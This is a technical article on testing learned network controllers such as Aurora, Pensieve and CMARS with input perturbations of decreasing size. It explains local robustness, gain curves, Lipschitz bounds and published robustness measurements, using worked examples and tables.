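# Testing a learned network controller with input perturbations of decreasing size: sensitivity, local robustness and formal verification

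## Learned network controllers and local robustness

A learned network controller is a neural network that repeatedly makes decisions in a communication network, such as how fast a computer should send data or which video quality a player should fetch next. Engineers have traditionally written such decision rules by hand. A learned controller's rule comes from training and is encoded in hundreds or thousands of numerical weights that nobody can read as a rule. One way to examine the controller without interpreting its weights is to add a small perturbation to an input and compare the outputs for the original and perturbed inputs.

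Congestion control adjusts a sender's rate to what the network can carry. Suppose the lowest latency a sender has measured on a path is 50 milliseconds, and the current latency is also 50. The path has room, so the controller raises the sending rate. Now suppose a busy processor adds half a millisecond to the measurement. The network has not changed, but the measured latency is now 1% above the minimum, and the controller cuts the rate instead. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, found reversals of this kind in a version of the congestion controller Aurora, with no input feature changing by more than 0.01.

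### Policies and how training produces them

The policy π is the function that maps the controller's input to its action. The input x is a list of numbers called input features, most of them recent measurements such as latency, throughput or packet loss. In a learned controller, π is a neural network made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) work through a toy network in which one neuron has weights −5 and 1 and constant 2. When both inputs are 1, the sum is −2, so the neuron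 outputs 0, and small changes to the inputs don't affect its output. A neighbouring neuron, with weights 1 and 2 and constant 1, outputs 4, and a small change to either input changes its output in proportion.

The weights usually come from reinforcement learning. At each time step t the controller receives an input, takes an action and then gets a numerical reward r_t. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected value of Σ γ^t r_t, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained Aurora on simulated links with this reward:

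10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

Here throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds, and loss is the share of packets that the receiver never acknowledged. The formula has no term that penalises a policy for producing very different outputs from two nearly identical inputs. Such a policy loses reward only if this inconsistency worsens performance on the links that the simulator generates.

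A trained controller can pick up patterns that hand-written rules miss. TCP CUBIC, the default rule in Linux, cuts its rate after any packet loss. When Jay and colleagues ran it on a link that dropped 1% of packets at random, it left much of the capacity unused, while their learned controller, Aurora, often raised its rate after a random loss. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) reports that Aurora used 93% of the capacity of a varying link, nearly 30 percentage points more than CUBIC. A controller that gains this much by responding to fine differences in its measurements could also respond to meaningless ones.

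### From network outputs to one action

Randomness helps during training. A controller that always takes the same action in the same situation never collects evidence about the alternatives, so many algorithms train a network that outputs a probability for each action and then draw the action at random. If the actions form a finite menu, the last layer has one neuron per action. The raw values of these neurons are the logits z₁, …, z_m, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

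pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

After training, operators commonly stop sampling actions and take the most probable one, as Zangooei and colleagues describe. Softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so the most probable action is the one with the largest logit, π(x) = argmaxᵢ zᵢ(x). Dethise, Canini and Narodytska use this property to omit softmax from their calculations in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*. When the action is continuous, the network typically outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the deterministic policy uses that mean.

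Because the controller takes the argmax of its logits, its action can change abruptly even though the logits vary continuously with the input. If the two largest logits are 1.000 and 0.999, a perturbation that lowers the first by 0.001 and raises the second by 0.001 switches the decision, however different the two actions are.

Running a controller deterministically makes its behavior predictable and reproducible. Eliyahu and colleagues give a further, theoretical reason: when the next state depends only on the current state and action, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. They add that a suboptimal policy may still benefit from randomness, which can move the system out of a poor local optimum.

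Learned network controllers differ in whether they choose actions at random. Dethise and colleagues report that Pensieve, the video controller described below, makes its final choice by a weighted random draw, and Eliyahu and colleagues had to train a deterministic variant before they could analyse it. Eliyahu and colleagues list Aurora among deterministic systems, but Zangooei and colleagues describe its action as drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. With a mean of 0.25, which corresponds to a modest increase, such a draw is negative about 31% of the time even without a perturbation. Comparing means or largest logits keeps this noise out of the test, but the result then describes a slightly different controller from one that samples its actions.

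### Three controllers

Pensieve, which Mao (2017) and co-authors presented in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, picks the quality of streamed video. The server stores each video in chunks of about four seconds, and in the usual test setting each chunk is available at 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 or 4300 kilobits per second. Before each download, the network receives 25 numbers: the last bitrate, the throughput and download time for each of the past eight chunks, the seconds of video in the player's buffer, the number of chunks left, and the size of the next chunk at each of the six bitrates. It outputs six logits, one per bitrate. Dethise and colleagues count around 110,000 trainable parameters. Training also uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, but only the first network runs afterwards, so a test can ignore the critic. Pensieve's reward penalizes changes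 in quality between consecutive chunks of one video, but not differences between the network's responses to two nearly equal inputs at the same moment.

Aurora divides time into short monitor intervals and sets one sending rate for each. From every interval it keeps three features: the latency ratio (mean latency divided by the lowest mean latency seen so far on the connection), the acknowledgment ratio (packets acknowledged divided by packets sent) and the latency gradient (how fast latency is rising or falling). Jay and colleagues used the acknowledgment ratio upside down, as sent over acknowledged. The network's single output a changes the previous rate x_{t−1} as follows:

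x_t = x_{t−1} · (1 + αa) if a ≥ 0, and x_t = x_{t−1} / (1 − αa) if a < 0

With α = 0.025, as in the original, an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and 28 such steps in a row roughly double it. The sign of the output a gives the direction of the adjustment, and one wrong sign has little effect on the rate unless the error recurs.

The name Aurora refers to several networks. The original has two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons and uses a smooth activation function, the hyperbolic tangent. Many verifiers (programs that try to prove a property of a network or find an input that breaks it) cannot handle this function. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, retrained the network and gave it ten intervals of history, for a total of 30 inputs. Zangooei and colleagues used a ReLU network with wider layers and three intervals of history, for a total of nine inputs. Both groups report performance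 comparable to the original, but networks with similar rewards can differ in sensitivity, so a finding about one is only tentative evidence about another.

CMARS works in mobile networks that operators divide into slices, each serving users with similar needs under a service agreement. *CoSlice* (Wang, Choi and Chen, 2026) describes the general problem as meeting each slice's agreement with as little radio capacity as possible while all slices share one limited budget. In the version that Zangooei and colleagues analyse, CMARS receives 19 features covering recent violations of the agreement, signal quality in each slice, the radio resources available, and summary figures for demand in the other slices. Its neural network then uses argmax to select the number of radio resource blocks for one slice from 15 or 30 possible levels. The network has two or three hidden layers of only 32 neurons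 each.

### Where small input changes come from

Pensieve and Aurora are both local systems under the classification in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020), because each collects its measurements at one device and decides for one video or one connection. Such a controller receives only imperfect measurements of how the network's state affected its own traffic, not the state itself. Zangooei and colleagues name variable measurement timing and limited precision as sources of error, along with real fluctuations that are too brief to deserve a response.

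Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated links with latencies from 50 to 500 milliseconds, then tested it on an emulated network that processed real packets. Processing added around one millisecond of noise, which the simulator had lacked, and Aurora performed poorly when the link latency was one millisecond. This is plausible because the same noise perturbs the latency ratio much more on a path with low latency. An extra millisecond raises the ratio from 1.00 to 1.01 when the minimum latency is 100 milliseconds, but doubles it when the minimum is 1 millisecond.

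*Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) identifies random loss on links with spare capacity as the main challenge in Aurora's original setting. If a sender transmits 50 packets in an interval and one is lost at random, the acknowledgment ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.98. This is the smallest possible change at that rate, so a test that changes the ratio by at most 0.01 doesn't cover the loss of even one packet.

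Someone may also change the inputs on purpose. Dethise and colleagues consider an adversary who partly controls the environment and can shift some measurements more easily than others. Robustness to an adversary requires a different kind of test from robustness to noise, because an adversary can search for a bad combination of changes that random noise would produce only by chance.

### Perturbation size, tolerance and local robustness

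Local robustness puts the informal demand, that small input changes should not cause large output changes, into a form that one can check. It has three ingredients. The fixed input x is the original input around which the test takes place. The perturbation size ε is the most by which any one feature may change. The tolerance d is the largest change in the action that still counts as acceptable. The policy is locally robust at x if

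|π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d for every perturbation s with |sᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

The limit applies to each feature separately, meaning that the L-infinity norm of s is at most ε. All 25 of Pensieve's features may therefore change by the full ε at once, each up or down independently. The property must hold for every s within the limit, so one bad s is enough to break it. The definition covers only one x. Region-wide robustness is a much stronger property that requires the same of every x in a stated range.

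For a continuous action such as Aurora's, d is the difference between two outputs. For a menu of actions, d is a number of levels, which may not be evenly spaced. In Pensieve's menu, the two lowest levels are 450 kilobits per second apart and the two highest are 1450 apart. Papers also differ on whether a change of exactly d counts as a violation. Zangooei and colleagues state a tolerance of three levels for Pensieve but count 720p against 240p, which are exactly three levels apart, as a violation, so their tolerance is two under the definition given here. Dethise and colleagues allow no change of bitrate, which is d = 0.

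A single ε makes sense only if it is scaled to each feature's range. In raw units, a change of 0.01 would mean ten milliseconds of buffered video for one feature and a hundredth of a chunk for another. Normalisation maps a feature x with lower bound l and upper bound u to (x − l)/(u − l), which runs from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.01 means one percent of the range. Dethise and colleagues achieve the same effect without rescaling the features, by letting feature i move by ε times the width of its range.

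Engineers still have to choose the bounds for rescaling each feature. The latency ratio has a minimum of 1 but no natural maximum, and doubling the width of its range doubles the raw change that the same ε permits. The size of a change also depends on how the feature is defined. At an acknowledgment ratio of 0.50, an increase of 0.01 lowers the inverted ratio that Jay and colleagues used by 0.039. Rescaling also doesn't make features equally noisy. A video player can measure its own buffer level far more accurately than the throughput of the path. Some features, such as the number of chunks left, take only whole values, so a very small perturbation to them produces an input that can never occur.

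Robustness tests of an image classifier can rely on human labels. If a person has labelled a picture as a cat and the slightly altered picture still shows a cat, any other answer is wrong. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such reference, since nobody knows the best action at each input beforehand. The formula above therefore compares the policy's output at x with its own outputs at nearby inputs. A policy that is consistently wrong around x can satisfy the formula, and a policy that always outputs the same action satisfies it everywhere.

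Setting d = 0, which allows no change in the decision, can also fail a policy that is working as intended. A video controller that uses more than one bitrate must switch between them somewhere, and at an input on the boundary even the smallest ε changes the decision, so every such controller fails the test at some inputs. A tolerance of one level (d = 1) allows an ordinary switch from 750 to 1200 kilobits per second but still catches a jump from 300 to 4300.

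## How outputs are measured under perturbations of decreasing size

To measure a policy's local sensitivity, a tester only has to run the policy, without looking at its weights. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a set of fixed inputs.
2. Normalise each feature so that its range runs from 0 to 1.
3. Choose a series of perturbation sizes ε, for example 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001.
4. Choose a set of directions. A direction u has one entry per feature, each between −1 and 1, and at least one entry is exactly −1 or 1.
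5. Run the policy on each fixed input x and on x + εu, for every direction and every size.
6. Record the change in the output.

With 1,000 inputs, 100 directions and five sizes, the test requires 500,000 perturbed runs, which take about a minute on a laptop if the network is as small as Pensieve's. The first four steps need more care, because a poor choice there can make the same policy look stable or erratic.

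### Fixed inputs

The most convenient source of inputs is a trace, a recording of how a link's capacity or delay varied over time. The tester runs the controller on a replay of the trace and saves every input it receives. These inputs are realistic, but consecutive ones overlap. When Pensieve moves to the next chunk, 14 of its 25 features are old values shifted one place down the history. A thousand consecutive inputs therefore carry much less information than a thousand from separate videos.

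Traces also leave out rare states. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 independent inputs from a large collection of traces and the action changes at none of them. At 95% confidence, the action could still change at up to 0.3% of the inputs in that collection. For a video player that decides every four seconds, that is up to about one decision every 22 minutes. The test also gives no information about states that the collection lacks. Zangooei and colleagues used a verifier on CMARS, the controller that allocates radio resources, and found that a perturbation of 0.001 moved the allocation from 3 resource units to 29. The cell was almost idle, with little traffic and few active devices. A trace from a busy cell might never contain that input.

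Testing on the training traces makes this problem worse. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) studied Orca, a learned controller that periodically adjusts the congestion window (the amount of data allowed in flight) proposed by TCP CUBIC. They point out that Orca was trained on a finite set of traces and may never have encountered some combinations of inputs, in which case poor rewards could not have corrected its behavior on them. A test on the same traces would miss those combinations too.

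The tester could instead draw each feature at random from its full range. This reaches idle cells and other neglected states, but it also generates many inputs that no network would produce, such as eight throughput readings that jump between the extremes. It's better to run both sets and report them separately, perhaps with a few extreme states written by hand, because a pooled result would depend on the mixture. Zangooei and colleagues mention a metric from earlier work, the share of sampled states at which a policy is locally robust. A different sampling rule changes this share too, even if the policy stays the same.

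### Normalisation and sizes

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) normalises observations before perturbing them. Some software normalises by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. In that case, ε = 0.01 means a hundredth of a standard deviation instead of a hundredth of the range. The tester has to freeze the mean and standard deviation, because otherwise each new input changes the scaling and the policy's output can differ between two runs on the same input.

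Clipping can shrink a perturbation when a feature is near the edge of its range. If the upper limit is 1 and the feature is at 0.995, adding 0.01 takes it outside the range, and clipping it back to 1 leaves a perturbation of only 0.005. The tester should record this actual size, because dividing the change in output by the intended 0.01 would understate the sensitivity.

The sizes in the example shrink by a factor of about three each time, which spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale over two orders of magnitude. Equal steps from 0.1 down to 0.02 would leave smaller sizes untested. The series should also include sizes above and below the errors the controller will meet. For instance, a loss of one packet in 50, or 0.02, falls between the sizes 0.01 and 0.03. Rounding error limits how small a perturbation can usefully be. Neural networks usually calculate with about seven significant digits,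 so outputs near 1 can be off by around a millionth. At ε = 0.000001, such an error would look like a real response as large as the perturbation.

The tester must use the same inputs and directions at every size, or chance differences between samples can look like an effect of size. Suppose that at every size the output moves by 20 times the perturbation for a tenth of all inputs and by the same amount as the perturbation for the rest. The true average ratio of output change to perturbation is then always 2.9. If the tester draws 50 new inputs for each size, the number with a ratio of 20 varies by chance, and the average could easily be 2.1 at one size and 3.7 at the next. With the same 50 inputs throughout, the average stays constant.

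When a test scales one perturbation direction, all the perturbed inputs lie on a straight line from x. The controller's action can switch at size 0.003 on that line and switch back by 0.01. Local robustness covers every perturbation *up to* ε, so a switch at 0.003 also violates it at ε = 0.01. A tester who wants to compare results with that definition should count an action that changes at one size as changed at all larger sizes.

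### Directions

The simplest directions change one feature at a time. Pensieve has 25 features, so it has 50 such directions, one up and one down for each feature. Testing them shows which measurements matter most but misses combined effects. Suppose the winning logit leads the runner-up by 0.015, and a small rise in either of two features cuts the lead by 0.010. The decision then changes only if both features rise together.

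Moving each of n features up or down by the full ε gives 2ⁿ directions. The Aurora network with nine inputs has 512, few enough to test them all. Pensieve has about 33.5 million for each fixed input, so a tester would sample them at random or use an attack to search for damaging ones. Testing all 512 directions still wouldn't prove that Aurora is robust, because a nonlinear network's output can change most when some features move by less than ε.

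How the inputs are measured suggests further directions in which to perturb them. In Pensieve's input, a download time that is too long makes the throughput for the same chunk too low, so a perturbation that raises one and lowers the other imitates this error. In Aurora, a latency reading that is too low becomes the connection's minimum and makes every later latency ratio too high. After three intervals, all three latency ratios in the input are too high. Perturbations with random signs shift all three ratios in the same direction only a quarter of the time.

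### Running the policy

The tester should compare the policy's deterministic outputs, which for Aurora are the network's means rather than actions sampled around them. Aurora samples actions with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the difference between two independent samples has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. If a perturbation shifts the mean by 0.01, the tester can measure the shift by comparing the means from two runs of the network, but using only sampled actions would take about 20,000 pairs at that one input for the shift to reach two standard errors.

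Shifting the mean still affects the actions of a controller that samples them from a distribution. Zangooei and colleagues count a reversal when the mean goes from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, or the other way. At those limits, each sampled action has the same sign as its mean with probability 0.69. If the mean goes from 0.25 to −0.25, the action is therefore positive before the perturbation and negative after it with probability 0.69², or 48%. (They give about 40%, but their formula yields 48%.) If the mean stayed at 0.25, a positive action would be followed by a negative one 21% of the time.

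When the controller chooses from a discrete set of actions, the tester records the logits and the action with the largest logit. The tester can check the set-up by running it with ε = 0. Any change in the output then comes from randomness or from a statistic that the software is still updating.

### Recorded quantities

Each pair of runs gives an absolute change and a gain:

absolute change = |π(x + εu) − π(x)|

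gain = |π(x + εu) − π(x)| / ε

If Aurora's output moves from 0.30 to 0.35 under a perturbation of 0.01, the absolute change is 0.05 and the gain is 5. For a controller that chooses from a set of actions, the tester also records the share of inputs whose action changes under at least one perturbation direction.

The chosen level alone does not show how close the policy is to switching, so it helps to calculate a gain for the logits as well. In a CMARS network with 15 levels, Zangooei and colleagues found an input at which the policy chose 9 resource units with a logit of 0.705. A perturbation of at most 0.01 lowered that logit to −0.018, and the policy chose 1 unit instead. The logit fell by 0.723, so its gain was at least 72.

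At each perturbation size, the tester records the largest output change over all directions for each fixed input, then reports the average, a high percentile and the maximum of these numbers. Treating 1,000 inputs with 100 directions each as 100,000 independent results would greatly exaggerate the precision. Suppose the output changes by 0.002 at 995 of 1,000 inputs and by 0.8 at the other five. The average is 0.006 and the 99th percentile is 0.002, so the large changes at the five inputs are visible only in the maximum of 0.8.

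The maximum tends to rise as the tester adds inputs and directions, so two controllers' maximums are comparable only if both were tested with the same number of each. An untested perturbation could always give a larger value.

### From output to sending rate

An output change of 0.5 has no practical meaning until the tester passes it through the controller's action rule. Take Aurora's rule with the original α = 0.025 and a current rate of 10 megabits per second. An output of 0.25 gives

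10 × (1 + 0.025 × 0.25) = 10.063 megabits per second

and an output of −0.25 gives

10 / (1 + 0.025 × 0.25) = 9.938 megabits per second.

The reversal lowers the new rate by about 1.2%. In general, the relative change in Aurora's rate is roughly α times the change in its output.

The same output change has a much larger effect under Orca's rule. Yang and colleagues give Orca's congestion window as 2^(2a) times the window that TCP CUBIC proposes, where a is the controller's output and lies between −1 and 1. If a falls by 0.5, the window halves. To compare controllers, a tester should therefore convert each output change into a percentage change in the rate or window, because the raw gains are not comparable.

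### One size for all features or a size for each

A single ε is easy to state and matches the usual definition of local robustness, but it treats every feature as equally uncertain. Eight of Pensieve's 25 features have almost no measurement error: the last bitrate, the number of chunks left and the six sizes of the next chunk. A switch caused by a false chunk count is therefore weak evidence of how the player responds to measurement noise.

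Alternatively, each feature i can change by at most ε·wᵢ, where the weight wᵢ is proportional to the feature's expected error. Throughput might get a weight of 1, the buffer level 0.1 and the chunk count 0. Reducing ε scales down all the limits together, so the test can still use a series of decreasing sizes. The general definition that Zangooei and colleagues use allows a separate limit for each feature, although their robustness tests set all the limits equal. Choosing the weights requires an estimate of each feature's error, and a wrong estimate can exclude a perturbation that causes problems.

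*Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) uses the policy itself to derive a separate perturbation size for each input feature. It first shows that features differ in their effect, using a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Without perturbation, the robot's policy earned a total reward of about 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angle gave a reward of 3,584, but adding 0.4 to its angular velocity cut the reward to 415. The most damaging feature also depended on the perturbation's size. It was the robot's height at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the torso's angular velocity at 0.4.

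Their method, PD-NUUS, looks for the largest perturbation limits that keep the loss of discounted reward within a chosen amount β. The limits vary by feature and by state. An exact solution would require knowing which states the robot visits under every possible attack, so they approximate the problem using states from undisturbed runs and add a penalty for perturbations that change the policy's behavior a lot. The limit for feature i in state s then has a simple form:

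rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s)

gᵢ(s) estimates how strongly a small change in the feature affects the expected reward, and Mᵢ(s) is a cautious estimate of how quickly that effect grows with the size of the change. The constant κ is the same for all features and states and rises with β. A feature's limit is small in states where the policy is sensitive to that feature.

Chen, Liu and Katz tested policies from four training algorithms, three of them designed for robustness, on three simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, a standard policy had a discounted reward of 421.5. The worst of four attacks reduced it by 84.8 at a uniform ε of 0.05 and by 399.2 at 0.20. A policy trained for robustness lost only 0.6 and 11.6 at the same sizes, so the loss is hard to predict from ε alone. Under PD-NUUS, with β, the intended limit on the loss, set to 5, 10, 20 and 40, the standard policy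 lost 12.3, 3.9, 17.2 and 34.2. Over all 48 combinations of robot, algorithm and β, the worst observed loss stayed within β in 77% of cases. Some of the other losses were far above β, such as 127.7 for one Hopper policy at β = 40.

None of these policies controls a network, and the method suits a different purpose from the measurement described here. Because it gives a fragile policy smaller perturbations, two controllers would face different tests. To compare them, a tester would do better to fix the weights beforehand from known measurement errors. A tester could still use PD-NUUS to find which features need the most precise measurement.

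### Published measurements at several sizes

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, tested congestion controllers at two perturbation sizes. They altered one input, the lowest round-trip time that the sender has measured, by up to 5% as a realistic error and by up to 50% as a stress test. The controllers were Orca, Canopy (the later name of C3, a version of Orca that Yang and colleagues trained with feedback from a verifier) and two hand-written rules, BBR and TCP Vegas. For each controller they trained an attacker to choose the perturbation at every step so as to lower the use of the link. They trained the attackers on four simulated traces and tested them on 14 others, with three runs per trace. The average share of the link's capacity in use was:

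| Controller | No perturbation | Up to 5% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% |
| Canopy (learned) | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| BBR (hand-written) | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| TCP Vegas (hand-written) | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% |

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues conclude that most of the controllers are robust to the smaller perturbation and that the learned ones are more robust than the others to the larger one. The averages fit this conclusion, but the delay figures qualify it. With a 5% perturbation, Orca's average queuing delay rose by 4% while its 95th percentile rose by 52%, an increase that average link use does not capture.

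Unlike the procedure above, the experiment doesn't hold the inputs or the direction of the perturbation fixed. Each perturbed decision changes the traffic and therefore the next input, so the disturbed and undisturbed runs soon stop sharing inputs. The attacker also reacts to those inputs, so its perturbations at 50% aren't enlarged copies of those at 5%. The experiment records the performance of the whole connection instead of the policy's own output, which could change a lot at some steps without affecting that performance much. It also tests only two perturbation sizes, neither below 5%.

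Yang and colleagues tested one perturbation size, adding uniform random noise of up to 5% to the delay that Orca observes. The controller then kept its window small even when the noisy reading indicated a nearly empty queue, leaving much of the link idle. They interpreted this as a lack of robustness to small noise. The effect on the connection is clear, but it is weaker evidence about the policy at a single input, because the two runs had diverged by then and Orca's other inputs, such as throughput, could also have differed. The window also depends on CUBIC's proposal, which changes with the history of the connection. Recording the network's output a on matched inputs would separate these causes.

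Neither *CCLab* nor *C3* reports how a policy's action changes over a series of shrinking perturbations, and Zangooei and colleagues set ε = 0.01 for all their robustness tests. Tests on simulated robots have used more perturbation sizes. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) attacked three robot policies with perturbations of up to 2.0. Hopper's reward was nearly zero at perturbations of 0.5 and above, while HalfCheetah's fell from 2,500 to about 1,500 at 2.0. They too recorded reward instead of the change in action, and most of that range is far above ordinary measurement noise in a network.

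## What the change in output across scales shows

For almost every fixed input, the output barely changes at the smallest perturbation size. This follows from how neural networks calculate and holds for good and bad controllers alike, so stability at that size doesn't distinguish between them. The useful results are the gain and the perturbation size at which the controller's behavior changes.

A function π is continuous at x if its output stays as close to π(x) as one likes whenever the input is close enough to x. Weighted sums, ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent are all continuous, and chaining continuous functions gives another continuous function, so a network built from them is continuous whatever its weights. The largest change in its output therefore shrinks to zero as the perturbation size ε does.

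Argmax is not continuous, but a small enough perturbation usually leaves the selected action unchanged. Suppose the largest logit exceeds the second largest by 0.2. Because the logits are continuous, there is some ε such that no perturbation up to that size moves any logit by 0.1 or more. The largest logit therefore stays the largest, and the action stays the same. The same argument holds for any positive lead, although a smaller lead may require a smaller ε. It fails only when the largest logits are tied, which means the input lies exactly on a decision boundary.

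Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that every classifier with real-valued features has inputs where it is not locally robust for any ε, unless it always gives the same answer. The answer must change somewhere on the straight line between two inputs with different answers, and at that point changes of at most ε, however small ε is, reach inputs with both answers. In their example, a one-feature classifier trained on five labelled points switches from class 0 to class 1 at x = 0.6946. It is not locally robust for any ε there, but at the training point x = 0.7 it is locally robust for every ε below 0.0054.

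They correctly infer that passing at selected inputs can't establish robustness at all inputs. They also call results that declare a network robust on the basis of sampled inputs "necessarily incorrect", which is too strong if the result only concerns those inputs. For example, the classifier is robust at 0.7 for ε = 0.005.

Few inputs lie exactly on a decision boundary, but many can lie close enough for a small perturbation to change the output. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a perturbation can change this classifier's answer at 2% of inputs when ε = 0.01 and at 0.2% when ε = 0.001. Most policies that choose from a fixed set of actions will show a similar proportional decline when ε is small. A tenfold drop in the share of unstable inputs may therefore only reflect a tenfold drop in ε. Dividing the share by ε removes this effect and indicates how densely decision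 boundaries run through the tested inputs.

### A policy with a bend

The following policy has two normalised inputs. A positive output means "raise the rate" and a negative one means "cut the rate".

π(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 20·ReLU(x₁ − 0.53)

At the fixed input (0.5, 0.5), the ReLU term is zero, so π = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the policy raises the rate. A perturbation (s₁, s₂) changes the output by

2s₁ − s₂ − 20·ReLU(s₁ − 0.03).

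If s₁ is at most 0.03, the ReLU term is zero and only the first two terms affect the output. Their sum is largest when the two features move in opposite directions by the full ε, which changes the output by 3ε. Once ε exceeds 0.03, raising both features by ε activates the ReLU term and changes the output by 2ε − ε − 20(ε − 0.03) = 0.6 − 19ε. The largest change in magnitude is therefore the larger of 3ε and 19ε − 0.6.

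| ε | A worst perturbation | Worst change | Gain | Perturbed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (+0.1, +0.1) | 1.3 | 13 | −0.8 |
| 0.05 | (+0.05, +0.05) | 0.35 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 0.03 | (−0.03, +0.03) | 0.09 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | (−0.01, +0.01) | 0.03 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | (−0.001, +0.001) | 0.003 | 3 | 0.497 |

The output first becomes negative when 1.1 − 19ε drops below zero, just above ε = 0.0579. A tester who used only the three smallest sizes would find a gain of exactly 3 each time. From that gain, they would expect the sign to flip at 0.5/3, or about 0.167, which is nearly three times the actual value. Testing even smaller sizes wouldn't help, because those tests would measure only the slope at (0.5, 0.5) and never reach the bend at x₁ = 0.53.

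The worst-case gain stays at 3 until ε = 0.0375, where 19ε − 0.6 overtakes 3ε, even though slightly smaller perturbations can already cross the bend. A tester can find where the behavior changes by adding sizes between those with different gains. Here, the gain is 4 at ε = 0.04 and 9 at ε = 0.06, and only the larger size flips the output's sign.

A real ReLU network has many such bends, one wherever a neuron's weighted sum crosses zero. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes how these bends divide the input space into linear regions, within each of which the network computes one linear formula. The output's value and slopes at one point in a region describe the network exactly throughout that region, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) explains. A network that uses the hyperbolic tangent, such as the original Aurora, has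 no such regions because its slope changes gradually.

### Shapes of the gain curve

The way the gain varies with ε at one fixed input depends on what lies nearby. The table compares four cases:

- a linear policy with a gain of 3,
- the policy above,
- an output that changes 50 times as fast as the input within 0.002 of the fixed input and is flat beyond that,
- a discrete action that moves by one level once the perturbation reaches 0.004.

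| ε | One linear piece | Bend nearby | Small steep patch | Discrete action near its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 3 | 50 | 0 |

A constant gain suggests that the perturbed inputs stay on one linear piece, or that the bends they cross make little difference. The gain may still change at sizes larger than those tested. A gain that grows with ε suggests that there is a steeper piece nearby.

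If a network is steep only in a small patch around an input, the gain falls as the perturbation grows beyond the patch. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports this pattern in an image network. In the direction of greatest local sensitivity, the gain for perturbations with a Euclidean length above 1,000 was much lower than the local slope implied. The network was very sensitive only in a small neighborhood of each image. For a controller, such a patch matters if ordinary measurement noise is about as large as the patch or smaller.

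For the discrete action, the gain rises as ε shrinks only because the tester divides the same one-level change by a smaller number. Reporting the size of the jump and the distance to the boundary separately is more useful than reporting the gain alone. For example, CMARS's jump of 26 resource units at ε = 0.001 gives a gain of 26,000, which is hard to interpret on its own.

Averaging over many inputs can hide these curves. In the one-feature classifier above, a perturbation of size ε can change the decision for a share 2ε of inputs, each with a gain of 1/ε. The average gain is therefore 2 at every size, provided ε is small enough not to reach the edges of the range. A smooth linear policy would also have a constant average gain, so a tester should look at curves for individual inputs before interpreting an average.

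Other measures of sensitivity can fall much faster than ε. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) uses the volume of a box that encloses every output the network can reach with perturbations up to ε. If a network has six logits and stays on one linear piece, each side of the tightest box shrinks in proportion to ε, so reducing ε tenfold makes the volume a million times smaller even though the gain hasn't changed.

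At extremely small sizes, rounding errors of around a millionth set a floor under the measured change, which becomes a false gain of 10 at ε = 0.0000001. At ε = 0.00000001, a computer using ordinary single precision can't distinguish 0.5 + ε from 0.5, so the output doesn't change at all. The gain rises and then drops to zero, much as it does for a discrete action near its boundary. Repeating the smallest sizes in double precision separates the two cases, because the false gain shrinks and a real switch stays. (Rounding complicates formal proofs too.)

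### Gain, Lipschitz constant and robustness radius

A measured gain belongs to one fixed input, one size and the directions tested. The Lipschitz constant L covers the whole function. It is the smallest number for which

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

No gain can exceed L, whichever input and perturbation size the tester chooses. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (Shamrai, 2025) uses this definition with Euclidean distance to study the effect of removing weights from a controller. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that, in general, L is the largest norm of the gradient, the list of slopes for all features, at any input. When the L-infinity norm measures the perturbation, the matching norm for the gradient is L1, the sum of the absolute slopes.

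In the worked policy, the gradient is (2, −1) before the bend and (−18, −1) after it. Their L1 norms are 3 and 19, so L = 19. The gain at (0.5, 0.5) is always below 19. Even at ε = 0.5, which covers the whole input range, it is 17.8, because a perturbation from this input has to cross 0.03 of the gentle piece before it reaches the steep one.

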